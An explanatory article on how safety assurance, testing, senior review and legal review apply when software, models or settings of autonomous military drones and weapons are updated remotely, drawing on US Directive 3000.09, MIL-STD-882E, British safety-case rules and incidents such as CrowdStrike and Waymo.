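# Safety assurance for software updates to autonomous military systems

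## What a remote update changes, and why military updates carry more risk

Safety assurance for software updates to autonomous military systems means building evidence-based confidence that a drone, an uncrewed boat, an aircraft or a ground robot will still behave acceptably in a stated use after someone changes its software remotely. Engineers often present the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for that use. The argument covers only that use, so a safety case for reconnaissance over open farmland does not justify using the system for a strike in a town, even if the machine and its software are identical.

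Many of these machines are edge assets, meaning they run their software on board rather than in a data centre, and they are often out of contact. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area before it attacks) from BAE Systems Bofors, with software from the Swedish firm Scaleout Systems. In a 2026 demonstration, it found possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive in under 320 seconds, without needing a radio link. A pilot stood by as a failsafe. In a separate test, Scaleout ran its detection model on a computer board that hobbyists can buy.

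An over-the-air update changes a machine's code, AI model or settings through a data link. Phones receive these updates routinely, but the practice suits safety-critical machines badly, for reasons Agirre sets out in *Safe and secure software updates on high-performance embedded systems*. To certify a system, an authority judges that it is safe enough for its intended use, traditionally before it enters service. Safety standards include a procedure for later modifications, but it often requires certifying the system again and assumes few or no modifications over the system's life. Cyber-security standards, however, call for regular patches. AI makes this conflict worse because nobody can work out in advance every effect a modification will have on complex decision-making software.

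### One update, from field data to first use

A drone whose onboard model identifies armoured vehicles in video may begin to miss when the enemy introduces new camouflage netting and decoys. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study that draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, concludes that target-recognition models need a continuous supply of real-world data for this reason. An update to the drone would go roughly as follows.

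1. Someone gets the drone's recordings back to the engineers. This can be slow. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, whom the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance quotes, said the US Navy took about 40 days to retrieve and analyse ship data after its first Red Sea engagement, and 48 hours plus some final checks by January 2025. Monitoring software can also flag drift, meaning field data that no longer resemble the training data. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs* catalogue entry describes such a tool (the unit is the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology).
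2. The engineers label the new images and retrain the model. Ukrainian firms, CSIS found, prefer small models and small datasets, partly because they can retrain them quickly. The US Army's C5ISR Center, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*, trains on imagery from a range of environments so that its models can find camouflaged targets.
3. A build converts the model into a form that the drone's chip can run. The conversion often rounds the model's numbers to save memory, so the model that flies may differ slightly from the one that left training.
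4. Testers carry out verification and validation (V&V): they check that the system meets its specification, and that the specification fits the real use. Part of this is the regression test, a repeat of earlier tests to find anything the change has broken. A model that has learned to see through netting may now mark a tractor under a tarpaulin as a tank.
5. A person or body with the authority to do so looks at the results and accepts the remaining risk.
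6. The developer signs the file cryptographically, so that the drone can reject a forged or altered one.
7. The file goes out by satellite, radio or cable. *SwarmUpdate* (2025), a paper on updating drone swarms, lists the obstacles as limited bandwidth, limited computing power and storage, and communication failures. Some drones will miss the transmission. The result is version skew: different software versions running in one fleet at the same time.
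8. The drone checks the signature, installs the new version and restarts. It should keep the old version so that operators can order a rollback, a return to the previous software.
9. The drone flies its first mission with the new model, in conditions that nobody staged. Its recordings become the data for the next round.

A release pipeline is the largely automated chain that builds, tests, signs and sends an update. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai* entry lists what the Pentagon wants in one: monitoring after deployment, data retrieval, rapid retraining, compilation for specific hardware, validation and redeployment.

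Several programmes aim to shorten the loop. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *DIU Contract Advances Rapid Edge AI Retraining for Counter-Drone Systems* (2026), two companies are to demonstrate retraining on the edge device itself, with a new model ready in hours rather than weeks and no data leaving the device. Australia, Britain and the United States had already retrained models in flight in April 2023, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023). Such demonstrations can show that fast retraining is possible without showing that the resulting models are safe to act on, and the time saved comes partly out of steps 4 and 5. Somebody still has to test and approve a model that changes in flight, presumably without the engineers who would normally do so.

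### What an update can change, and what can send it

Code is the part that programmers write. They can read a change line by line and trace which other functions depend on it, which makes code the most familiar of the three kinds of change. A code change can still be large. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes a Northrop Grumman test aircraft that switched between three companies' autonomy software during one three-hour flight in April 2026.

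Model weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that determine how a model turns a picture into a label. Nobody writes them by hand, and reading them reveals very little. Retraining can shift all of them slightly, so a reviewer cannot check only the part that changed and has to rely on tests. Distribution methods also lag behind. *SwarmUpdate* points out that earlier schemes for updating swarms all assumed that the drones were identical and that the update was code or ordinary data.

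Settings and data include radar modes, maps, lists of known signals and alarm thresholds. Changing them can help a crew defend a ship, but it can also cause widespread failures, even though it looks like the least risky kind of update. Defense One (2025) reports that the crew of the destroyer USS Stockdale used threat analysis from a local base to adjust their radar and tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before a Houthi attack. In July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that it classed as configuration data rather than code, as The Hacker News (2024) notes. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* explains that the file supplied 21 input fields to a program built for 20, which made the program read past the end of its memory and crash the machine. Microsoft put the number of affected Windows devices at about 8.5 million, according to TechTarget's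 *CrowdStrike*. Lowering the confidence score at which a drone reports a target from 0.8 to 0.6 may change who gets killed, even though the code and model weights stay the same.

It also matters what sends the update. An automated pipeline can release a version as soon as it passes a set of tests, so people have approved the tests and the rules but perhaps not that version. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Execs Say Navy UV Fleets Need Rapid, Secure Updating* describes a similar proposal for the US Navy's uncrewed fleets, in which onboard device managers work out which updates a vehicle needs, fetch them from a cloud service, and install and test them with minimal human intervention. If a vendor's server sends the update, a company outside the chain of command may choose when to release it, as CrowdStrike did for its customers.

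The newest possibility is that an AI agent, software that plans and carries out a task in several steps, could prepare updates under human approval. The closest public military example involves cyber work rather than weapon updates. TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions* describes agents in specialised cyber roles, with human commanders deciding which risks the agents may handle. If an agent prepared weapon updates, human approval would be a safeguard only to the extent that the approver could check the update independently in the time available.

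### Why the same defect costs more in a weapon

The CrowdStrike file was live for 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. It disrupted hospitals and airlines, and Delta Air Lines alone put its losses at about $500 million. Technicians could repair the computers, but if a faulty update causes an autonomous weapon to strike the wrong vehicle, rolling back the software cannot undo the deaths.

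Military updates also carry more risk because an enemy is trying to defeat the system. Office software has attackers too, but in war the enemy can test decoys, paint, smoke and jamming against a deployed model every day and keep using whatever works. A test set describes past conditions, but the enemy can influence future ones and will steer towards the cases where the model does worst. The Lieber Institute article adds that validation becomes particularly difficult where jamming disrupts how a machine combines data from its sensors.

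The usual protection for machines that move is a runtime monitor, a simpler, separately checked component that watches the main software and overrides it when a limit is near. The monitor needs something safe to switch to. An office computer can just stop, but a drone over a town must come down somewhere, and an air-defence system that shuts itself off leaves a crew exposed to attack.

Driverless taxis have shown that "stop and wait" can cause serious problems even in peacetime. When a power cut darkened about 30% of San Francisco in December 2025, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. At least three hindered emergency services, and one delay held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the stalls to a cautious rule from early deployment,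 when the fleet was smaller. The cars could treat dark signals as four-way stops, and got through more than 7,000 of them that day, but the rule had them sometimes ask a remote human for confirmation, and the requests piled up. Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update.

### One release, a thousand machines

The San Francisco case was also a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many machines fail in the same way. Updates create the conditions for this by putting the same software on every machine.

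Suppose 1,000 drones each fly one mission, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that none fails is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Usually no more than two drones fail, and a commander can plan for that.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 drones have the same defect, and that its trigger, such as a certain jamming signal, occurs in one round out of every 1,000 and reaches every drone. The risk for a single drone on a single mission is unchanged, but when the trigger occurs, all 1,000 drones fail together.

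| | Independent faults | Shared defect, shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per round | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a round | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in one round | effectively zero | 0.1% |
| Chance of 100 rounds with no failure at all | effectively zero | about 90% |

The defect in the last row is the most worrying because it can bring down every drone at once. A fleet with this defect would still have a 90% chance of flying 100 rounds, or 100,000 missions, without a loss, and would then look far safer than the fleet that occasionally loses a drone. The 0.1% figure also understates the risk because the trigger need not occur by chance. An enemy who discovers the jamming signal can transmit it on the day of an attack.

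Real fleets fall somewhere between the two columns, since drones in different places meet different conditions and some run software versions without the defect. Staged release, in which a few machines get the update first, limits the damage if the trigger appears before the rest are updated. In a civilian example of a shared defect, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle in December 2023, and a second Waymo car hit the same truck a few minutes later. Nobody was hurt. Both cars had mispredicted the truck's motion in the same way, as Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains. The company began deploying a fix nine days after the collisions and finished on January 12.

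### The risk of not updating

Keeping the old software can also kill people, if the machine cannot cope with jamming, fires at decoys, or has a fault that everyone already knows about. In 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery failed to stop a missile the day before its corrected software arrived. Maria Berlinska of the Victory Drones project told a Kyiv forum in September 2026 that technology at the front in Ukraine can change within several months, and that "whoever is faster is more likely to stay alive", according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*.

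The Red Sea campaign is the best public example of updating military software during combat. After the destroyer Carney shot down three cruise missiles in October 2023, a US Navy team began analyzing the radar and combat-system data from each engagement. According to Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024), the Navy and Lockheed Martin then changed the software of Aegis, the ships' combat system. A carrier strike group preparing to deploy tested the changes before the new version went to ships in the Middle East. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks reported "a significant increase in capability". Lockheed Martin (2025) says in a sponsored article that going from a stated need to a certified update takes days. Crews could hardly have made up for weak software by hand, because anti-ship missiles leave only seconds to react, as a member of the Navy's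 programming team told WHRO in *Programmers at Dam Neck aid Norfolk-based ships in the Red Sea*.

It is hard to say how much of the ships' success came from the updates. The claims come from the officers and the contractor responsible for them, and Marks would not describe the changes for security reasons. He also said that existing tactics were solid and needed changes only at the margins. The Ukrainian figures show a larger gain, but it comes from adding a capability and not from one routine update. CSIS reports that successful strikes rise from around 10–20% to around 70–80% when drones have autonomous navigation. Software also has limits as a remedy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine revives its grounded fleet of 500+ US-made Puma drones* reports that jamming had grounded the fleet and that the drones needed a new communications system to fly again. Still, it seems right that the old version's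 safety record comes from conditions that the enemy is changing.

Each further day of testing keeps the old software in use. Suppose its weakness causes *h* deaths a day on average, a serious undetected defect in the new version would cause *H* deaths, and *p* is the chance that such a defect remains. Another day of testing is worthwhile if it reduces *p* × *H* by more than *h*. If *h* is 0.1 and *H* is 50, that day of testing must reduce *p* by more than 0.2 percentage points. Commanders can often estimate *h* from recent losses but rarely have a good figure for *p*, so the pressure to release tends to be much easier to see than the reason to wait.

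Several kinds of evidence bear on that missing figure, but none supplies it alone. Written requirements set out what a programme must do before release, but don't show whether anyone did it. Statistical theory can be used to calculate how much failure-free testing a claimed failure rate would need. Experiments and trials show how particular systems behaved after a change, under conditions the experimenters chose. Accident reports can identify causes but can't be used to calculate failure rates, because nobody investigates the updates that went fine. Auditors and reporters can compare a programme's practice with its rules, though usually some time after the event and only as far as its records and staff allow. Records from disconnected equipment show how long overseers go without knowing what a machine is running or doing, and how late a correction can reach it.

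## What the rules require when a weapon's software changes

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), issued by the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The directive replaced a 2012 edition and may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September.

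The January 2023 edition of the directive still seems to be the latest public version as of early December 2026, though the evidence is mostly the lack of any mention of a newer one. The Congressional Research Service (2026) named it as the latest in March, and the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still gave that date on 13 August, three weeks before the deadline. Reporting since then has covered other documents. For example, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable for a new drone command and doesn't mention the directive. The department could also have changed the directive without announcing it, so the 2023 edition may already be out of date. It revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026 without telling the public, and the change came out only after Bloomberg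 saw a copy, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

It's hard to predict how an update to the rules would change testing. The update must fit the memorandum's general policy, which calls for both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing and validation. Drafters could use that policy to justify either shorter or stricter tests. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would offset the risk if a revision compressed testing. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to draft standard methods for testing AI, including methods for keeping systems up to standard once they are in service.

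The department can rewrite a directive on its own, but not a statute. A Senate bill would put some of the directive's protocols into law, including duties to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel approved rules of this kind. But Congress had not passed the defence act as of 17 November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the act's future uncertain.

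### What must follow a change after operational testing

Before a weapon enters full service, it normally goes through initial operational test and evaluation, a trial in realistic conditions with typical users. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets the standards for these trials. Under Section 3 of the 2023 directive, a change made after the trial requires the following work.

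1. The programme collects data from the system and puts the change through "appropriate" V&V and testing, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded.
2. Testers check the software with the best means the department has, using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.
3. The same tests have to identify any new operating states and other relevant changes. An operating state is a variable, or a set of them, that reflects the status of the system.
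4. Each new or revised state gets "appropriate and tailored" testing, to find out how the system behaves in it.
5. If the change alters the state transition matrix, the table of which states can lead to which, the whole weapon may have to go through operational testing again.

The Director decides how far steps 4 and 5 go.

Suppose a strike drone has six states: transit, search, track, wait for approval, attack and return. Its matrix has 36 cells, one for each pair of states. In the old software, the drone can enter "attack" only from "wait for approval". An update lets it go straight from "track" to "attack" if it loses its radio link, which opens a cell that was closed before without adding a state. The procedure works well for a code change like this, because engineers who compare the old matrix with the new one will find the newly opened cell, and the Director can order a full trial.

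Comparing matrices works less well for a retrained model. The drone retrained to see through camouflage netting still has the same six states and 36 cells, so comparing its old and new matrices shows no difference. But the drone now moves from "search" to "track" in response to different pictures, so it may attack different things. Step 1 still applies, because the directive covers "any further changes". How much protection that step gives depends on whether the programme counts telling a tank from a tractor as a critical safety feature. The directive does not list such features.

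The definition of operating state is broad enough that a strict engineer could get round this by including the model's version or its confidence score. Nearly every retraining would then create new states, each of which would need tests. The text also allows a coarser definition, under which a programme in a hurry could find no new states.

The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* explicitly required a regression test and additional testing of each new state, without leaving the matter to the Director. The 2023 edition dropped the word "regression" and added "appropriate" and "tailored". There is a decent technical reason for the change, since many battlefield images have no recorded correct answer to use in a regression test, and simulation or a fresh trial may reveal more. But programme managers who want to do less testing can now cite the new wording to justify it.

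Before fielding, the programme must also show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, so a weapon that its makers can't update fails the review. The programme also needs monitoring that detects changes in the environment, the incoming data and how people use the weapon. New testing can therefore become necessary even when the software hasn't changed, for example because the enemy has started to use decoys.

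The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It doesn't set an acceptable error rate or a required number of tests. How many tests would be enough is partly a question of statistics.

### When a modified weapon goes back to senior officials

The directive's second safeguard is a review by senior officials. Whether an update needs one depends first on whether the weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not.

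A drone that attacks the column its operator has marked is semi-autonomous, and a drone that attacks any tank of a given type inside a box on the map is autonomous. An update to the targeting menu can move a weapon from semi-autonomous to autonomous without changing the airframe, the warhead or even the recognition model. These definitions determine which updates reach senior officials, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they need tightening.

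An autonomous weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. If an update makes a non-autonomous weapon autonomous, the weapon must go through both reviews unless one of the exemptions below applies.

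If the officials have already approved an autonomous weapon, a modified version needs a new review only when it differs substantially in at least one of five respects:

- its algorithms;
- its missions;
- the environments it is meant for;
- its targets;
- the countermeasures that the enemy is likely to use.

The difference must also take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval, so the wording of that approval is very important. If officials approved attacks on "armoured vehicles in open terrain", a model that also recognises supply trucks needs a new review. If they approved attacks on "military ground vehicles", the same model may not need one.

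The netting update may or may not count as a substantial change. The enemy's countermeasures have changed, and arguably so has the algorithm, since the numbers in the model are different. The programme could reply that the update only restores the performance the officials originally approved. That argument is reasonable, but it would apply to almost any retraining, including one that introduces a new kind of mistake. A service can request advice from a working group of Pentagon offices, but a programme that considers its own change minor has little reason to do so. The directive calls for programmes to document a decision that a weapon falls under an exemption, but not a decision that a change isn't substantial.

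The exemptions from senior review cover semi-autonomous weapons, and also the following autonomous ones:

- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only materiel (equipment rather than people);
- weapons under an operator's supervision that engage materiel to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
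- weapons that use non-lethal and non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

These weapons still have to meet the testing rules in Section 3. Combatant commanders may not modify them to work outside the exempt uses without specific approval, even if the modification is only a change of settings, such as switching off the operator's supervision on a ship's defensive gun.

The directive doesn't cover cyber tools, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or anything that isn't a weapon system. Excluding unarmed platforms leaves a sizeable gap. A reconnaissance drone may use the same recognition model as a strike drone and pass its detections to an artillery battery. If an update makes the model mistake tractors for tanks, either drone may cause deaths, but the directive's testing rules don't apply to the reconnaissance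 drone, though other safety and acquisition rules may.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the testing duties in Section 3 or the separate duty to carry out a legal review.

The 2023 directive gives the duties to test weapons and submit them for review to the military departments, Special Operations Command, and the defence agencies and field activities. It doesn't settle whether the planned Autonomous Warfare Command would have these duties. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and Vincent reports that it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. If it buys and modifies its own drones, it would presumably need the same duties, and an update to the directive would be the obvious place to assign them.

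### A looser rule for counter-drone weapons

The best public sign of where policy is heading is a narrower order, a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth issued in late September 2026. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the department's summary. Under the order, a service will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". Officials may grant interim or conditional approvals when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable.

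Section 3 of the directive requires some V&V for any change made after operational testing, whereas counter-drone weapons need a new review only if someone first concludes that a change is material and creates a new risk. But people often discover a new risk only by doing the review. It's also unclear whether a weapon with a new software version still has the same configuration. If it doesn't, the order doesn't remove any review requirements, but if it does, a long series of small updates could be released under one old review.

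Officials must also record any delay or denial of an update as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The rule has some merit, because most approval systems never count the harm that waiting can cause. But the summary mentions no matching record for officials who approve an update too early, so most officials would approve more updates.

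The order doesn't amend Directive 3000.09, and it covers only counter-drone weapons. The department's summary adds that it doesn't authorise compromises to public safety.

### How MIL-STD-882E grades software

The directive relies on MIL-STD-882E for system safety. The Pentagon issued this standard in May 2012 and amended it in September 2023. Contracts cite standards by edition, so a programme follows edition E until its contract cites a later one.

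For hardware, the standard combines the severity of an accident with its probability. Software doesn't wear out, and past flights are little help in estimating how often a particular function will fail. So for software the standard replaces probability with the software's degree of control, meaning how much it can do before something else can stop it.

Severity has four levels. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cause a loss of at least $1 million. It is marginal if it could make somebody miss a day of work or cause a loss of at least $100,000, and negligible if the harm would be less than that. The standard also grades environmental damage.

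Control has five categories:

- Category 1, autonomous: the software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can detect a fault and intervene in time.
- Category 2, semi-autonomous: the software controls dangerous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. This category also includes displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident.
- Category 3, redundant fault tolerant: the software issues a command that somebody or something else has to complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, and there are several independent safeguards against each hazard.
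- Category 4, influential: operators use the information in their decisions but don't have to act on it to avoid an accident.
- Category 5, no safety impact.

The standard uses "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" to describe whether anything can stop the software, whereas Directive 3000.09 uses them to describe who selects the target.

Engineers look up the two grades in a matrix and read off the software criticality index, from 1 (the most critical) to 5.

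| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigour, which is the safety work the programme must do. At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and then run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they may skip analysing the code, and at index 3 they may also skip analysing the design. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no safety work once safety engineers have confirmed the classification.

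#### A targeting model and a map display

Suppose a drone marks vehicles on a screen, and its operator picks one and fires. A model update then lets the drone pick and attack a vehicle on its own. It could mistakenly attack a civilian or friendly vehicle and kill people, so the severity is catastrophic. If the drone is out of contact, nobody can intervene, so the software is in category 1 and the index is 1.

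The developer might add an abort button that works for ten seconds whenever there is a radio link. If the link is reliable, the update might then move to category 2. But the index would still be 1, because categories 1 and 2 have the same index in the catastrophic column. To change the index to 2, the programme would need several independent safeguards against hitting the wrong vehicle. A geofence (a boundary that the drone may not cross) wouldn't count as one, because it prevents attacks outside the permitted area but not attacks on the wrong vehicle within it.

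Now take an update to the operator's map display. Its index depends on what the operator does with the map.

| Update | Control category | Index | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model selects and attacks, with nobody able to stop it | 1 | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth tests |
| Same model, with an abort button and a reliable link | 2 | 1 | The same |
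| Map shows friendly troops, and the operator must stop an attack if they appear | 2 | 1 | The same |
| Map shows roads and place names for general orientation | 4 | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth tests |
| New colours for the menu buttons | 5 | 5 | None |

The first four rows all have catastrophic severity, including the map display, because a misleading map can also contribute to a death. The third row shows why it's risky to approve a display update with little scrutiny. If the new version draws friendly troops 300 metres from where they are, the operator may let an attack on them go ahead, and the standard treats that software as strictly as the targeting model. A programme could argue for category 3 if the operator had several independent ways to check where the troops were.

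The standard is weak on retrained models. Index 1 requires an analysis of the code, but retraining changes only the weights. Engineers could meet that requirement in full by analysing every line of the program that runs the model, and still learn nothing about what the update changed. Evidence about the change would have to come from the in-depth safety tests, and the standard doesn't specify how many to run.

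A programme can also depart from the default level of rigour. If it doesn't complete the work for index 1, the standard requires it to document the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal risk assessment so that a senior acquisition official can accept the high risk. This is sensible for an urgent fix, provided that someone with enough authority actually reviews it. The index depends on the software's function, not the size of the change, so a one-line fix to target selection still gets index 1. The standard includes a task for reviewing each engineering change, but contractors have to perform it only if their contract requires it.

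### The British safety case

Britain's Ministry of Defence sets out its rules for AI in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024. (A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, applies across the ministry.) Part 1 is a directive, so the people it covers have to follow it. It applies to AI from planning and model development through testing to use, and it requires each major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. It supplements the ministry's existing safety rules.

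Those rules include two Defence Standards. Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety management in general and requires the contractor to produce a safety case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Defence Standard 00-055 covers software and programmable electronics, which it calls programmable elements. In the 1990s it required mathematical proof methods for the most critical software. The modern version lets a supplier propose a recognised civil standard if the supplier can show that the standard is good enough for the military use.

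An American programme can check its work against a list of tasks, while a British one has to persuade a reviewer. The British approach works better for a learned model because the supplier can use whatever evidence fits, rather than having to rely on code analysis that reveals little about the model. But it depends on reviewers who know enough to find flaws in a well-written argument. Compliance with the American list is easier to check, though a programme can also more easily complete the tasks without thinking.

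A safety case describes one configuration. When the software changes, each claim in the case stands only if its evidence still applies to the new version. For the netting update, part of the work might look like this.

| Claim in the old case | Evidence for it | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stays inside its area | Tests of a runtime monitor that turns it back | Still valid if the monitor is the same and still gets enough time on the chip |
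| The drone can tell armoured vehicles from farm machinery | Results on a set of labelled images | No longer valid: testers must repeat the test and add pictures of nets and tarpaulins |
| Operators notice when the model is wrong | A trial with operators and the old model | Doubtful, because the new model may make different mistakes |
| The drone can go back to its old software | A bench test of the rollback | Still valid if both versions still fit in memory |

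The first row is easy to get wrong because a new model can undermine the evidence for the monitor even when nobody has changed the monitor. If the new model is larger and uses more of the processor, for example, the monitor may react half a second late. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (1999), by Tim Kelly and John McDermid, safety engineers at the University of York, describes a way to trace such effects. The engineer draws the argument as a diagram, marks the items that the change has called into question and follows the links upwards to every claim that depends on them. The diagram shows which claims the change could affect, but somebody still has to judge whether it does affect them.

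One of the ministry's past safety cases missed the effect of earlier changes. In September 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) traced the fire risk to hot-air ducts and refuelling equipment that engineers had added at different times between about 1969 and 1989. The ministry and its contractors had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before the fire. Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years. The Nimrod's changes were to hardware, but a drone fleet whose software gets a new model every week could go through as many changes in a few months as the Nimrod did in decades, and a good safety record would tempt people to make the same assumption.

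### When a modified weapon needs a new legal review

A weapon that does what its users intend may still be unlawful to use, so it needs a legal review as well as a safety assessment. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to check whether a weapon's use would be lawful when they study, develop, acquire or adopt "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it carries out legal reviews as a matter of policy.

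Article 36 doesn't mention modifications, so whether it requires a review of a changed weapon depends on whether the change makes the weapon a new one. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a broad view in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006). It includes existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function, and weapons that a state modifies after they have passed a review. The American directive requires a legal review of any intended "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, whether or not the weapon counts as new. But it doesn't define "modification", so which changes require a review is still open to dispute.

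An update that lets a drone attack people when it could previously attack only vehicles changes the drone's function, so it clearly needs a review. A new battery indicator clearly doesn't need one. Lawyers have good arguments both for and against reviewing a retrained model when the targets and warhead stay the same.

The argument for a new review is that the first one relied on evidence about the old model. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish between military targets and civilians. If a weapon chooses its own targets, its ability to do this depends largely on its model. Suppose the lawyers approved version 1 because it had confused ambulances with troop carriers in only 2 out of 1,000 test images. They would still not know the error rate of version 2, which may be 20 in 1,000. *Article 36 Reviews* (2017), by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International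 Peace Research Institute, makes the related point that if a system keeps learning in use, the weapon the lawyers reviewed may no longer be the weapon the force is using. A model retrained in flight, as in the 2023 trial by Australia, Britain and the United States, would be an extreme case.

One argument against reviewing every update is that a drone adopted to attack armoured vehicles is still the same weapon after retraining, much as a rifle is still the same rifle when it gets a better sight. The other argument is that reviews would delay updates. For counter-drone weapons, Hegseth's memorandum sets a general limit of 10 days for a legal review, counted from when the lawyers have the information they need. If a unit retrained its model every day and each version needed a full 10-day review, about ten reviews would be open at any time, and every model in use would be at least ten days old.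 The enemy would have had that time to adapt, and an outdated model may hit more civilians. States might respond by updating less often or reviewing carelessly.

I don't think either side can win this with a general rule, since a lot depends on why the lawyers approved the weapon.

If reviewers approved a weapon because commanders would use it only in empty desert or far out at sea, retraining its model changes little. But if their approval relied on the model's ability to recognise an ambulance, retraining has changed what they relied on, and they need at least the new test results.

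A possible compromise is for lawyers to review the retraining process in advance. They would approve a set of targets and surroundings, a test set, and a maximum rate of confusion between targets and protected vehicles. A new version within these limits could be released without another review, and one outside them would go back to the lawyers. The US Food and Drug Administration already allows something similar for AI software in medical devices, under a predetermined change control plan. In war, however, a model can stay within the limits when tested on images from months earlier and still fail on the vehicles it now encounters.

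The officials who handle a legal review can also change at short notice. The first version of the counter-drone memorandum routed completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through a deputy general counsel. Vincent reports that the corrected copy of 5 November routes them through the counter-drone task force's legal adviser instead and omits a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with the deputy. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change.

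### What the wording leaves to judgement

None of these documents shows whether anyone carried out the duties in it, and some official guidance creates no duty. The Pentagon's 2021 tenets for responsible AI, issued in a memo, encourage monitoring after deployment but don't require it. Three of ten officials on AI projects told government auditors they didn't know whether such monitoring would happen, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

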